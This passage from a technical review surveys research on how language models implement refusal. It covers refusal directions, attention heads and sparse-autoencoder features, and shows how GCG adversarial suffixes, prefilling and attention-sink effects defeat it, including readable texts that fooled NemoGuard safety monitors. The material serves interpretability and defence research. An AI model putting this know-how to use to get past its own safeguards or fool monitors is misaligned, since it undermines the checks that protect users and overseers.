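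Those layers may matter a great deal. Zhou et al. replaced only the attention weights in the Llama-2 chat model with those from the base model, which had no safety training. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the original chat model. Safety training in this model therefore seems to have relied on attention learned in pretraining and made its decisive changes to other weights. The overlap between the important heads in Llama-2 and Vicuna, which share a base model, also supports this interpretation. He et al. also found the main refusing and agreeing heads at the same locations in both models.

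*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which attention recognises harm and feed-forward layers (MLPs) write the refusal. The paper bases this on 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In Llama-2 7B, however, He and colleagues found that no individual feed-forward layer contributed much to refusal. Both findings could hold if many layers each write a little, since the 2026 measurements are summed across layers.

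### Features from sparse autoencoders

A whole head or layer may do several jobs at once, so some researchers use finer units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_k a_k v_k .$$

Each vector $v_k$ is called a feature, the number $a_k$ is its strength on the current token, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training keeps most strengths at zero, which is meant to make each remaining feature correspond to a single concept.

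In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction, estimated how much each affected the first word of the reply, and kept 20. Reversing the sign of those features made both models answer harmful requests. When the team ranked features by this effect without first narrowing them by the refusal direction, the search often returned irrelevant ones.

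Yeo and colleagues then compared seven categories of harm. Some refusal features (7 in Gemma, 10 in Llama) appeared in every category, while others were specific to certain categories. Suppressing the shared features stopped refusals more effectively than suppressing the category-specific ones, even within the latter's own categories. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the category-specific features represent harmful subjects, such as violence or drugs, and trigger the shared features, which produce the refusal.

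They tested this by suppressing the harm features and measuring the effect on the refusal features. In Gemma the suppression rate was 0.48, compared with 0.05 when they suppressed random features. In Llama it was 0.51, compared with 0.19. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", also fell much further than in the random control. This is good evidence that harm features influence refusal features, but with rates of only about one half, other inputs may also affect them.

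In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched the same two models for sets of features whose removal turned a refusal into an answer. They succeeded on 70% of 861 harmful prompts with Llama but 33% with Gemma. Across all prompts, they needed 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Removing equal numbers of random active features caused no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma, so the effect depended on which features were removed.

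Many of the selected features had been inactive on these prompts, yet removing only the active ones cut the number of successes to 372 in Llama and 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues infer that the inactive features are backups, which switch on when others are removed. This would fit the finding that Llama-2 7B still refuses without its six refusal heads.

The evidence for backups is weaker in Llama than in Gemma. About 74% of the inactive features in Llama switched on at special tokens after the removal, nearly all of them at the marker that begins the text. That marker comes before the request, and a token can't receive information from later ones, so activity there can't be a response to harmful content. It may be a side effect of the intervention. Yeo and colleagues had excluded this token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large. In Gemma, the backup features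 switched on at a wider range of tokens. Strengthening them at the first token made Gemma call meditation harmful and, at higher strength, refuse to discuss it, which suggests they can contribute to refusal in that model.

It is also unclear what most of the features represent. Automatic descriptions linked most of them to punctuation and programming. When Prakash and colleagues sorted Llama's features by the types of harm that activated them, the labels matched those of human annotators only 13.42% of the time. Researchers can therefore find that a feature affects refusal without understanding why. The dictionaries are also unstable. In earlier work cited by Prakash and colleagues, autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

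### More than one direction

Both feature searches started from the refusal direction, so they were unlikely to find a mechanism that did not involve it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched more widely in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, using gradients to find directions that passed the two causal tests and left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They tested Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Removing the new directions harmed TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average than removing the difference-of-means direction, so some of the earlier damage came from how researchers had estimated the direction.

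They next looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Such a region, which they call a concept cone, contains every combination of N perpendicular directions with weights that are zero or positive, apart from the zero vector:

$$\mathcal{R}_N=\Big\{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k b_k\;:\;\lambda_k\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}.$$

With N = 1, the cone is the single direction described by Arditi and colleagues. With N = 2, it is a wedge between two directions, and any direction inside the wedge should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone and report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they examined.

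However, the effect weakened as they added dimensions, and more of the sampled directions did little. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, possibly because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B).

A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that researchers can reach from several angles. Perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other within one layer, but later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a second one perpendicular to it also became weaker in the later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if removing either leaves the presence of the other unchanged at every layer l:

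$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu},\lambda\big),\qquad \cos\!\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda},\mu\big).$$

The cosine measures how closely the residual stream points along a direction. The search enforced this condition only approximately, but it found several such directions. Each affected refusal more than a random direction would, although those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several at once stopped more refusals than removing one, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the original refusal direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of the process.

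The search may have limited how much its directions could differ, because it trained them all to produce the same sample answers. Two directions can also leave each other unchanged in the residual stream and still influence the same later decision, so this kind of independence doesn't prove that the model has several complete refusal mechanisms.

The single-direction result makes it unlikely that the model has several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal alone, because removing one direction would leave the others still able to cause refusals. But the original direction can't be the only one that matters, because directions independent of it also control refusal. Both findings would fit a model that adds up several signals and refuses if the total passes a threshold. Removing one large signal would bring a harmful request below the threshold, and adding enough of any one signal would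 push a harmless request above it. Neither team tested this directly. If this is right, an adversarial suffix would only have to weaken some of the signals.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, of tasks the model can't do and of requests that are too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Yet steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. A possible explanation, based on analysis with sparse autoencoders, is that all the refusals share a core of features, while other features shape the style of each kind.

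### From the request to the reply

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) patched different token positions across 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The effect on refusal began at the harmful word, in the early and middle layers. It peaked at the tokens immediately after that word, in the middle layers, and weakened towards the end of the prompt. This agrees with the signal that Arditi and Obeso found just after the request in Llama-2 7B. Measurements at the last token alone, which are common in this field, therefore miss the point where the effect is strongest.

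The information must still reach the last template token, from which the model predicts the first word of its response. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction at that position in Qwen 1.8B. On ordinary harmful requests, these heads attended mainly to the request itself, so they are an obvious place to look for a suffix's effect.

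*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested whether detection heads, which respond to harmful content, influence refusal heads, which write to the refusal direction, in six model architectures. Disabling the detection heads weakens the refusal heads, but both might depend on some earlier component. The experiment therefore swapped the detection heads' output between harmful and neutral prompts and held everything else fixed. In five of the six models, output from harmful prompts raised the refusal heads' contribution, and output from neutral prompts lowered it. Swapping in one direction accounted for 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference between harmful and neutral runs, and swapping in the other accounted for 39.4% to 70.6%. The detection heads do influence the refusal heads in those five models, but much of the signal evidently takes other routes.

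This, together with the link from harm features to refusal features, gives an outline of the refusal circuit. The model registers harmful content in its early and middle layers, attention carries the information forward, and later components raise the score of a refusal word. Researchers have shown parts of this sequence in different models, using different units and methods. With a complete circuit, the model would still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones even if everything outside the circuit were disabled. The experiments described here only disable or replace selected parts, and they leave much of the signal unexplained.

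### Newer and larger models

The refusal direction has the widest support. The 2024 tests included models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, and *Risk and Refusal* (2026) validated a refusal direction in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on requests not used to find it. But the simple difference-of-means estimate may work less well in some newer model families. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many Qwen2.5 models, most of the candidate directions it produced had side effects too large for them to be useful.

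Most evidence on the components comes from smaller models. The studies of individual heads and features described above used models of at most 13 or 14 billion parameters, often Llama-2, which dates from 2023. Larger Qwen2.5 models have more refusal dimensions than smaller ones, which suggests that redundancy could make circuits harder to trace in larger models.

Reasoning models write a long passage before they answer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* tested six models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and found that, throughout this reasoning, a simple classifier could detect from the model's internal values whether the request was harmful, but the feed-forward layers pushed strongly towards refusal only when the answer began.

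## What does an optimised suffix do to the model's attention?

On an ordinary harmful request, the attention heads that write most to Qwen 1.8B's refusal direction attend mainly to the request. When Arditi and colleagues added a successful suffix, much of that attention moved to the suffix. Researchers call this attention hijacking. Later work uses the term for a suffix that supplies most of what attention writes at the chat-template tokens, reducing the request's contribution. There is good evidence that hijacking happens, but it is less clear how much of the attack's success comes from reduced attention to the request and how much from what the suffix writes instead.

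### Attention moves from the request to the suffix

Arditi and colleagues tested an adversarial suffix that worked on many requests, using 128 harmful requests that the model refused without it. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a new random string of tokens of the same length. In each run, they measured how closely the residual stream at the last token pointed along the refusal direction. The alignment was very high for the requests alone and stayed high with the random strings. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of 128 harmless requests.

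The random strings were also unreadable, so the loss of the refusal signal depends on the particular tokens in the suffix, not just on gibberish following the request. But the random strings weren't optimised for anything, so this control can't show whether the effect is specific to jailbreaks. A string optimised to make the model reply in French might also attract an unusual amount of attention.

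Arditi and colleagues then measured how much individual heads and feed-forward layers wrote along the refusal direction. For an attention head at the last position i, the calculation is

$$\hat r\cdot \mathrm{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,\big(\hat r\cdot x_jW_VW_O\big).$$

The term in brackets is what the head would contribute towards refusal if it attended only to token j. The head's actual contribution is the average of these terms, weighted by attention. The suffix can't change the bracketed terms for the request's tokens, because those tokens come before it. But it can lower the average by reducing the attention on those tokens, or by adding low or negative terms of its own.

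The team followed the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests without a suffix. These heads contributed far less with the adversarial suffix than with no suffix or a random string. The adversarial suffix also shifted more of their attention from the request to the suffix than the random strings did.

A hypothetical example shows how such a shift could remove the refusal signal from an attention head's output. Suppose the request tokens contribute +2.0 towards refusal and the suffix tokens contribute −0.5, each weighted by its share of the head's attention. If the request gets 80% of the attention and the suffix gets 20%, the output is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 1.5. If the split is reversed, the output is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0. The request tokens still carry as much information about harm as before, but much less of it reaches the head's output.

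| Attention on request | Attention on suffix | Suffix tokens write | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −8.0 | 0 |

In the second row, most of the drop (1.2 of the 1.5) comes from lost attention to the request, and the rest comes from the greater weight on the suffix's negative value. In the third row, the suffix writes nothing but still removes most of the signal by taking up attention. In the last row, the attention split is normal and the suffix cancels the signal only through what it writes, so the effect would not show up in a plot of attention scores.

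The measurements in Qwen 1.8B look most like the second or third row, but Arditi and colleagues only observed the attention and did not change it to see whether refusal returned. They also chose the eight heads by their contributions to ordinary refusals, so they could have missed heads that become important only when a suffix is present. They acknowledge that the analysis covers one model and one suffix and doesn't fully explain how suffixes work.

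The weakening of the refusal signal reported in 2024 also appears in other models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the measurement across the layers of several models, using the most and least powerful suffixes for each. On average, harmful prompts without a suffix aligned most closely with the refusal direction. However, a weaker refusal signal doesn't by itself show that attention caused the change.

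### Blocking the suffix's paths

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the role of attention by intervening on it. They had 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, so their findings don't depend on the quirks of a single string. Information from a suffix can flow directly only to the chat-template tokens or to the tokens of the reply.

Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked these routes separately, using attention knockout on successful jailbreaks. The path to the chat-template tokens was critical to the attack, while the direct path to the reply mattered less. This is somewhat surprising, since a harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens and each of them can attend to the suffix. The team describes the mechanism as shallow because the suffix evidently has much of its effect before the first word of the answer.

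They also ran a patching experiment with 300 pairs of prompts, replacing internal values at the chat-template tokens. Patching tests whether these positions already hold the information that decides between refusal and compliance. Knockout instead tests whether that information has to come directly from the suffix. Both experiments led the team to the same short stretch of the prompt.

GCG's objective may partly explain why the mechanism is shallow. The search favours suffixes that make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, so any suffix that scores well must somehow influence the last template token, where the model predicts the first word. The result may therefore reflect what GCG optimises as much as how Gemma2-2B refuses. Prefilling, where the experimenter supplies the first words of the reply, needs a separate test because the result concerns replies that the model starts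 itself.

Another limitation is that knockout removes the suffix's contribution and also redistributes the suffix's attention among the remaining tokens. In the invented example, the head would then give all its attention to the request and write +2.0, which is more than the 1.5 it wrote with the original split. Refusal might return because the request regained attention, because the suffix's negative contribution disappeared, or for both reasons.

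Knockout shows that the path from suffix to template is important, and two more precise experiments would help explain why. The first would hold the attention scores fixed and replace only the values the head reads from the suffix tokens, for example with values from a random string. If the attack still worked, taking attention from the request would be enough, whereas a refusal would mean that the suffix's content matters too. The second would keep the suffix's values and restore the original split of attention.

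### The dominance score

Because attention scores alone are a poor measure of a suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated a dominance score, based on the vectors that attention actually writes. For position i in one layer, let $Y_{i\leftarrow j}$ be everything that all the heads together write there from token j:

$$Y_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_h a^{h}_{ij}\,x_jW^{h}_VW^{h}_O,\qquad Y_i=\sum_{j\le i}Y_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

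The vector $Y_i$ is the layer's whole attention output at that position. The dominance of a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, is the part of this output that T accounts for:

$$D_T(i)=\frac{\Big\langle \sum_{j\in T}Y_{i\leftarrow j}\,,\;Y_i\Big\rangle}{\lVert Y_i\rVert^2}.$$

The numerator is larger when the group writes a long vector that points the same way as the total. Dividing by the squared length of the total makes all the groups' scores add up to one.

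Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the suffix wrote (3, 1) to it while the request wrote (1, −1). The total would be (4, 0), with a squared length of 16. The suffix's dominance would be (3 × 4 + 1 × 0)/16 = 0.75 and the request's would be 0.25. The second components cancel, so they don't affect either score. A group's score is negative if its contribution points away from the total. If the suffix wrote (5, 0) and the request wrote (−1, 0), their scores would be 1.25 and −0.25.

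Dominance can differ greatly from plain attention. If a head puts 90% of its attention on a token whose vector has length 0.1, and 10% on one whose vector has length 3 and points the same way, the first token contributes 0.09 and the second 0.3. The second token therefore has about 77% of the dominance with only a tenth of the attention.

GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the five other kinds of suffix that Ben-Tov and colleagues compared them with. Any text placed after a request has some influence on the template tokens, but GCG suffixes had abnormally high influence. Because dominance scores add up to one, a higher score for the suffix means a lower combined score for everything else, including the request. This difference in dominance is stronger evidence of hijacking than a shift in attention scores, because dominance measures the output of the attention layers.

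Dominance also varied among GCG suffixes, and those that worked on more requests tended to hijack more strongly. Reducing hijacking while the model runs has since become a possible defence. Both findings make it less likely that the high scores are an irrelevant by-product of the search.

However, the score does not measure the direction in which the suffix pushes. A suffix could account for 90% of the attention output and still push mostly towards refusal, or in a direction unrelated to it. Checking this requires projecting the suffix's part of the output onto the refusal direction, as in the single-head formula above. Dominance also describes only one layer's attention output, which can be small compared with what the residual stream already contains. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not study the feed-forward layers, which process that output and may write much of the refusal themselves.

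This last gap could make hijacking look less important than it is. The feed-forward layers at the template tokens may depend on attention for information that a request is harmful. If they do, a suffix that cuts off this information would weaken their contribution too, and measurements of attention heads alone would not include that loss.

### Attention sinks

Even without an attack, models attend heavily to certain tokens, called attention sinks. A sink receives far more attention than its content explains and is most often the first token of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks in every kind of autoregressive (next-token) language model they examined, including small ones, and with many kinds of input.

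The usual explanation is that a head's attention scores must add up to one, so the head has no direct way to attend to nothing, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes sinks as places to put this unused attention. The lab found that models produced gibberish in long conversations once the oldest tokens were deleted to save memory. Always keeping the first four tokens solved the problem, even though they usually had little to do with the conversation.

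*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks also stop a model from mixing too much information between tokens. Each attention layer blends vectors from different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become hard to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to a sink adds little to the residual stream, so it leaves the information already there intact.

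The formula for attention makes it easy for one token to crowd out the rest. Before the final scaling, each token has a raw score, and its share of attention is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

If ten tokens each have a raw score of 0, each gets 10% of the attention. If an eleventh token has a raw score of 4, it gets about 85%, and the others get about 1.5% each. A suffix can therefore draw attention away from a longer request with only a few tokens that have high raw scores.

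*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks increased attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. The results held across several models and suffix-based attacks, so this evidence is broader than the observations from Qwen 1.8B and the experiments on Gemma2-2B.

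These percentages are relative changes. An increase of 276% means that the attack succeeded 3.76 times as often, so the largest gain came from an attack that had originally succeeded on less than 27% of requests. A reduction of 84% would lower a success rate of 50% to 8%. Both figures are maximums, and the effect in other models or attacks may have been much smaller.

Still, strengthening the sinks raised attack success and weakening them lowered it, which is good evidence that they contribute to it. The weakening result is harder to interpret on its own, because intervening on attention can make a model less coherent, and an incoherent reply would also count as a failed attack. The attack also sometimes succeeded even under the largest reduction, which could mean that the sinks were not fully suppressed or that the suffixes have other ways to work.

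The study proposes that the suffix sinks do more than absorb attention, and traces their effect to changes along the refusal direction that build up over the layers and gradually suppress the refusal signal. An ordinary sink, by contrast, absorbs attention harmlessly. In the table above, it would resemble the third row, where the suffix writes nothing and some of the refusal signal remains. A suffix sink would be closer to the second row, where the suffix also writes against refusal.

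Small losses at every layer can add up to a large one by the final layer, which could explain why a suffix doesn't need to disable any one head completely.

### What the suffix writes

Yin and colleagues provide more direct evidence about what attention carries. In Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B, they traced the refusal direction backwards through the attention heads to find what each head would have to output for that direction to appear in the middle layers. They then compared each head's activity on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful attacks.

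To compare two sets of measurements, they calculated how far their distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$ overlapped:

$$\mathrm{OVL}=\int \min\big(p_1(x),p_2(x)\big)\,dx.$$

An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they are completely separate. The team first selected heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and harmless requests, then looked among these for heads whose activity also changed clearly under attack. One group, mostly in the early layers, responded to ordinary harmful requests but became much less active when an attack succeeded.

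A token-by-token breakdown traced this suppression to negative contributions from the tokens the attack had added. These tokens therefore counteracted the refusal signal, and may also have drawn attention away from the request. When Yin and colleagues intervened on just eight of the suppressed heads, with no attack present, the rate of harmful answers to normally refused requests rose from 0% to over 95%. Weakening these heads is therefore enough to stop refusal, though the team acknowledges that real attacks may also stop it in other ways.

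Other heads, mainly in the middle layers, remained active under attack or became more active, which is relevant to whether the model still detects the harm. A suffix therefore does not affect all heads in the same way, and an average over the whole model could hide strong suppression in a few of them.

Because the sample mixed GCG with other attacks, the breakdown by token may not describe GCG suffixes in particular. The backward tracing also follows only the attention heads, so it can't show whether the negative content originated in feed-forward layers.

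That possibility matters because attention only moves information between positions. The information a head takes from a suffix token depends on the residual stream at that position, which earlier feed-forward layers have already changed in all but the first layer. An explanation that starts with attention may therefore leave out earlier steps in the process.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) found such an earlier stage in a different kind of model. It examined four BERT-family safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe and do not write replies. Developers can use such classifiers to screen user messages to a chat model. The study used activation patching and a faster gradient-based approximation of it, attribution patching, to find out how GCG suffixes fooled the classifiers.

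In all four classifiers, the adversarial signal first formed in early feed-forward layers, at the positions of the suffix tokens, and attention then carried it to other positions. The keys at the suffix tokens were important in this second step. Keys help determine how much attention a token receives, so a shift in attention was part of how the signal spread.

Separately optimised suffixes also activated many of the same feed-forward neurons, the pattern detectors inside those layers. These shared neurons were few, and the study could interpret what they responded to. It used those interpretations to write readable texts that also misled NemoGuard safety monitors, which are about ten times larger. This was a demanding test of the interpretations, because the texts were new and the monitors were outside the original analysis. The result suggests that the classifiers relied on superficial patterns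 in the text, and that the search had found those patterns.

Chat models could work differently. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so a suffix can change how the classifier represents the request before it. In a chat model, the suffix can't do this, because tokens attend only to earlier ones. The search also has a different goal, because an attack on a classifier only has to produce the wrong label, whereas an attack on a chat model has to make it begin an answer and continue it. The particular neurons found in the classifiers may have no counterpart in a chat model.

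But a chat model's design allows the same two stages. Its feed-forward layers process every suffix token, and later attention layers can carry the result to the template tokens. The shift in attention in Qwen 1.8B and the knockout results in Gemma2-2B are both consistent with this. Blocking attention from the suffix would stop the attack whether the adversarial content came from the original tokens or from feed-forward layers that had processed them. Researchers could distinguish the two by patching the feed-forward outputs at the suffix positions and checking whether the template tokens still received a signal against refusal.

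### When attention stays on the request

The clearest evidence that hijacking is not always necessary comes from changing the order of the prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared attacks that put the optimised tokens after the request with attacks that put them before it, in five chat models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. It measured how much attention the target reply's tokens gave, on average, to the request and to the optimised tokens.

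When the optimised tokens were a suffix, the later layers attended more to them, in line with the earlier work. When they came before the request, most layers still attended mainly to the request, even though the attacks succeeded. With this placement, the early layers attended more to the optimised tokens than the later layers did, but this did not account for every case.

Token order may explain this. When the optimised tokens come first, the request's tokens can attend to them, which can change the residual stream at the request before the reply begins. Later heads might then attend to the request as usual but receive altered information. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this directly. Their measurement also starts from the reply, while the experiments on Gemma2-2B found that the important path led to the template tokens, so the averages could have missed some hijacking there.

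Even so, successful attacks don't all show the same attention pattern. Large shifts towards the optimised tokens may be typical of suffixes because a suffix can't alter the request's tokens and competes with them for attention. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend combining attention measurements with others, such as measurements of the refusal direction. The combination would also show when a head attends to the request but no longer passes on a signal to refuse.

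## Is refusal decided only in the first words of the reply?

GCG's loss covers only the opening of the reply, and in Gemma2-2B its suffixes have most of their effect at the chat-template tokens just before that opening. Both facts would make sense if safety training had mainly taught models to choose different first words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) argues that this is largely what happened. It calls safety training shallow when it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, enough to produce a basic refusal.

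### What safety training changes

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test the effect of these words alone, Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' replies with them.

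Base Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when no opening was supplied. Starting its reply with "I cannot" lowered the rate to 16.4%, and starting it with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. The longer phrase lowered base Gemma 7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that starts with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions, and a base model has already learned this from ordinary writing. Training could therefore make a model look safe just by making an apology the likely opening.

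Qi and colleagues then checked whether real training had done this. They gave each chat model and its base model the same harmful request x and the same harmful answer h, which a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 had written. At every position k in the answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

$$D(k)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\;\big\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big).$$

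This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. If a chat model opened with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and its base model did the reverse, the divergence at the first token would be about 1.76. For both the Llama-2 and Gemma pairs, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

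Neither main stage of safety training does much to change a model's predictions after the first words of a reply. People who write demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model generates itself, and once those nearly always open with an apology, there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

In the extreme case, training would reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leave the rest untouched:

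$$\pi(h\mid x)=\underbrace{\pi(h_1\mid x)}_{0}\times\underbrace{\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)}_{1}=0.$$

This model would never give the answer in an ordinary test, but would give it in full if someone supplied the first token.

The divergence curve is weaker evidence than it may look. A low value means the two models agree, and any two competent models may agree more after reading several sentences of the same answer, whether or not safety is involved. Prefilling is a more direct test because it shows what the chat model does after a harmful start.

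### After a harmful start

Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2 7B's replies with the first tokens of harmful answers. Without prefilling, the chat model almost never complied with harmful requests. With five tokens prefilled, it gave harmful answers to 42.1% of them, and with ten tokens to 51.5%. Prefilling forty tokens raised the rate only to 57.0%.

The shallow account predicts the steep rise at the start but doesn't fully explain the levelling off. The model still avoided a harmful answer more than 40% of the time when forty tokens of one were already in place. Safety training evidently had some effect beyond the opening, even in this model.

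An attacker who can only write the user's message can't prefill the reply, but GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model write the agreeable opening itself. If safety training is shallow, the suffix needs to do little else, because after the opening the chat model predicts much as the base model would, and the base model would usually answer. This would explain why GCG can succeed by targeting only a short opening.

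Chance can also produce a different opening. Sampling replies under varied settings, with no suffix or prefilling, produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests. Qi and colleagues attribute this to samples that happened not to begin with the usual apology.

Further training of chat models on harmful examples showed the same concentration at the start of the reply. Such training normally destroys refusal, and it raised Llama-2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose to only 4.6% when the training loss kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens only weakly. Protecting the opening was therefore enough to preserve most refusals. But the model started these replies itself, so the result doesn't show what it would have done after a prefilled start.

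### Training a model to recover

If refusal fails because training never covered replies that begin harmfully, adding such replies to the training data should help. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model learned to refuse immediately, and in the other half it saw the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse. Neither human writers nor the model would normally produce the resulting text, because it is incoherent, with an instruction that stops partway and turns into an apology.

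A second set of ordinary requests, paired with the original model's own answers, kept the model from changing in other ways. The full loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big],$$

where r is the refusal, k the number of harmful tokens already in place, and x′ and y′ an ordinary request and its answer. The training increased the divergence from the base model at later positions. It had little effect on general ability: the score on MMLU went from 46.3% to 46.6%, and the score on AlpacaEval, which rates the quality of answers, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

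| Attack on Llama-2 7B | Success before | Success after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% | 92% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% | 50% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% | 71% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% | 79% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% | 99% |

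The training nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks, but GCG still succeeded half as often as before on HEx-PHI. If a suffix only produced an agreeable opening, the retrained model should have recovered about as often as it did after prefilling. The suffix may keep suppressing refusal after the reply has begun, because it stays in the prompt. Or the learned recovery may not have fully carried over to prompts with suffixes, because the training examples contained harmful beginnings but no suffixes.

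Qi and colleagues tested the remedy by retraining a finished chat model, since Llama-2's original training pipeline isn't public. They don't present it as a complete defence, and they think attacks designed to defeat it might succeed.

Changing preference training can also extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged models also resisted prefilling better, which the paper attributes to the deeper suppression. Standard DPO still had a measurable effect at those positions, so the depth of safety training is a matter of degree.

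### Pressure to continue against pressure to refuse

The shallow account describes where safety training has its effect, but does less to explain why a model that has started a harmful answer continues it. A common proposal is that pretraining gives the model a strong tendency to continue a text the way it began, and that safety training adds an opposing tendency to refuse. This could explain both prefilling results, because the base model declines when its reply starts with an apology, and the chat model completes a harmful answer that has been started for it.

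Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the tendencies to continue and to refuse in the attention heads of Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using a jailbreak related to prefilling, they placed the same short phrase either inside the user's message, where the models usually refused, or outside it, where they were much more likely to continue into a harmful answer. Patching showed that a few heads in Llama-2 7B, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the difference between the two versions.

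The team then set these heads' outputs to zero one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the jailbreak then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if it succeeded less often. Multiplying the heads' outputs by five had the opposite effects. On AdvBench, the jailbreak normally succeeded on 16.0% of requests. Strengthening three safety heads lowered this to 4.4%, and strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

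Deng and colleagues defined the safety heads and continuation heads by their effect on the jailbreak's success, so it isn't surprising that strengthening the two groups moved success in opposite directions. A control with random heads is more informative. The team's steering method, which favours the safety heads over the continuation heads while the model writes, reduced the jailbreak's success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10% in Llama-2 7B. With randomly chosen heads, it reduced success only to 53%. The choice of heads therefore matters, but this doesn't prove that a "continuation head" promotes continuing text in general. It could instead help the model follow instructions or begin an answer in the expected format.

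The experiments also stopped each reply after 32 tokens, so they cover roughly the same part of the reply as the shallow account and can't show whether the heads keep competing later. Deng and colleagues did not test adversarial suffixes, so their results don't show whether the same heads compete under GCG.

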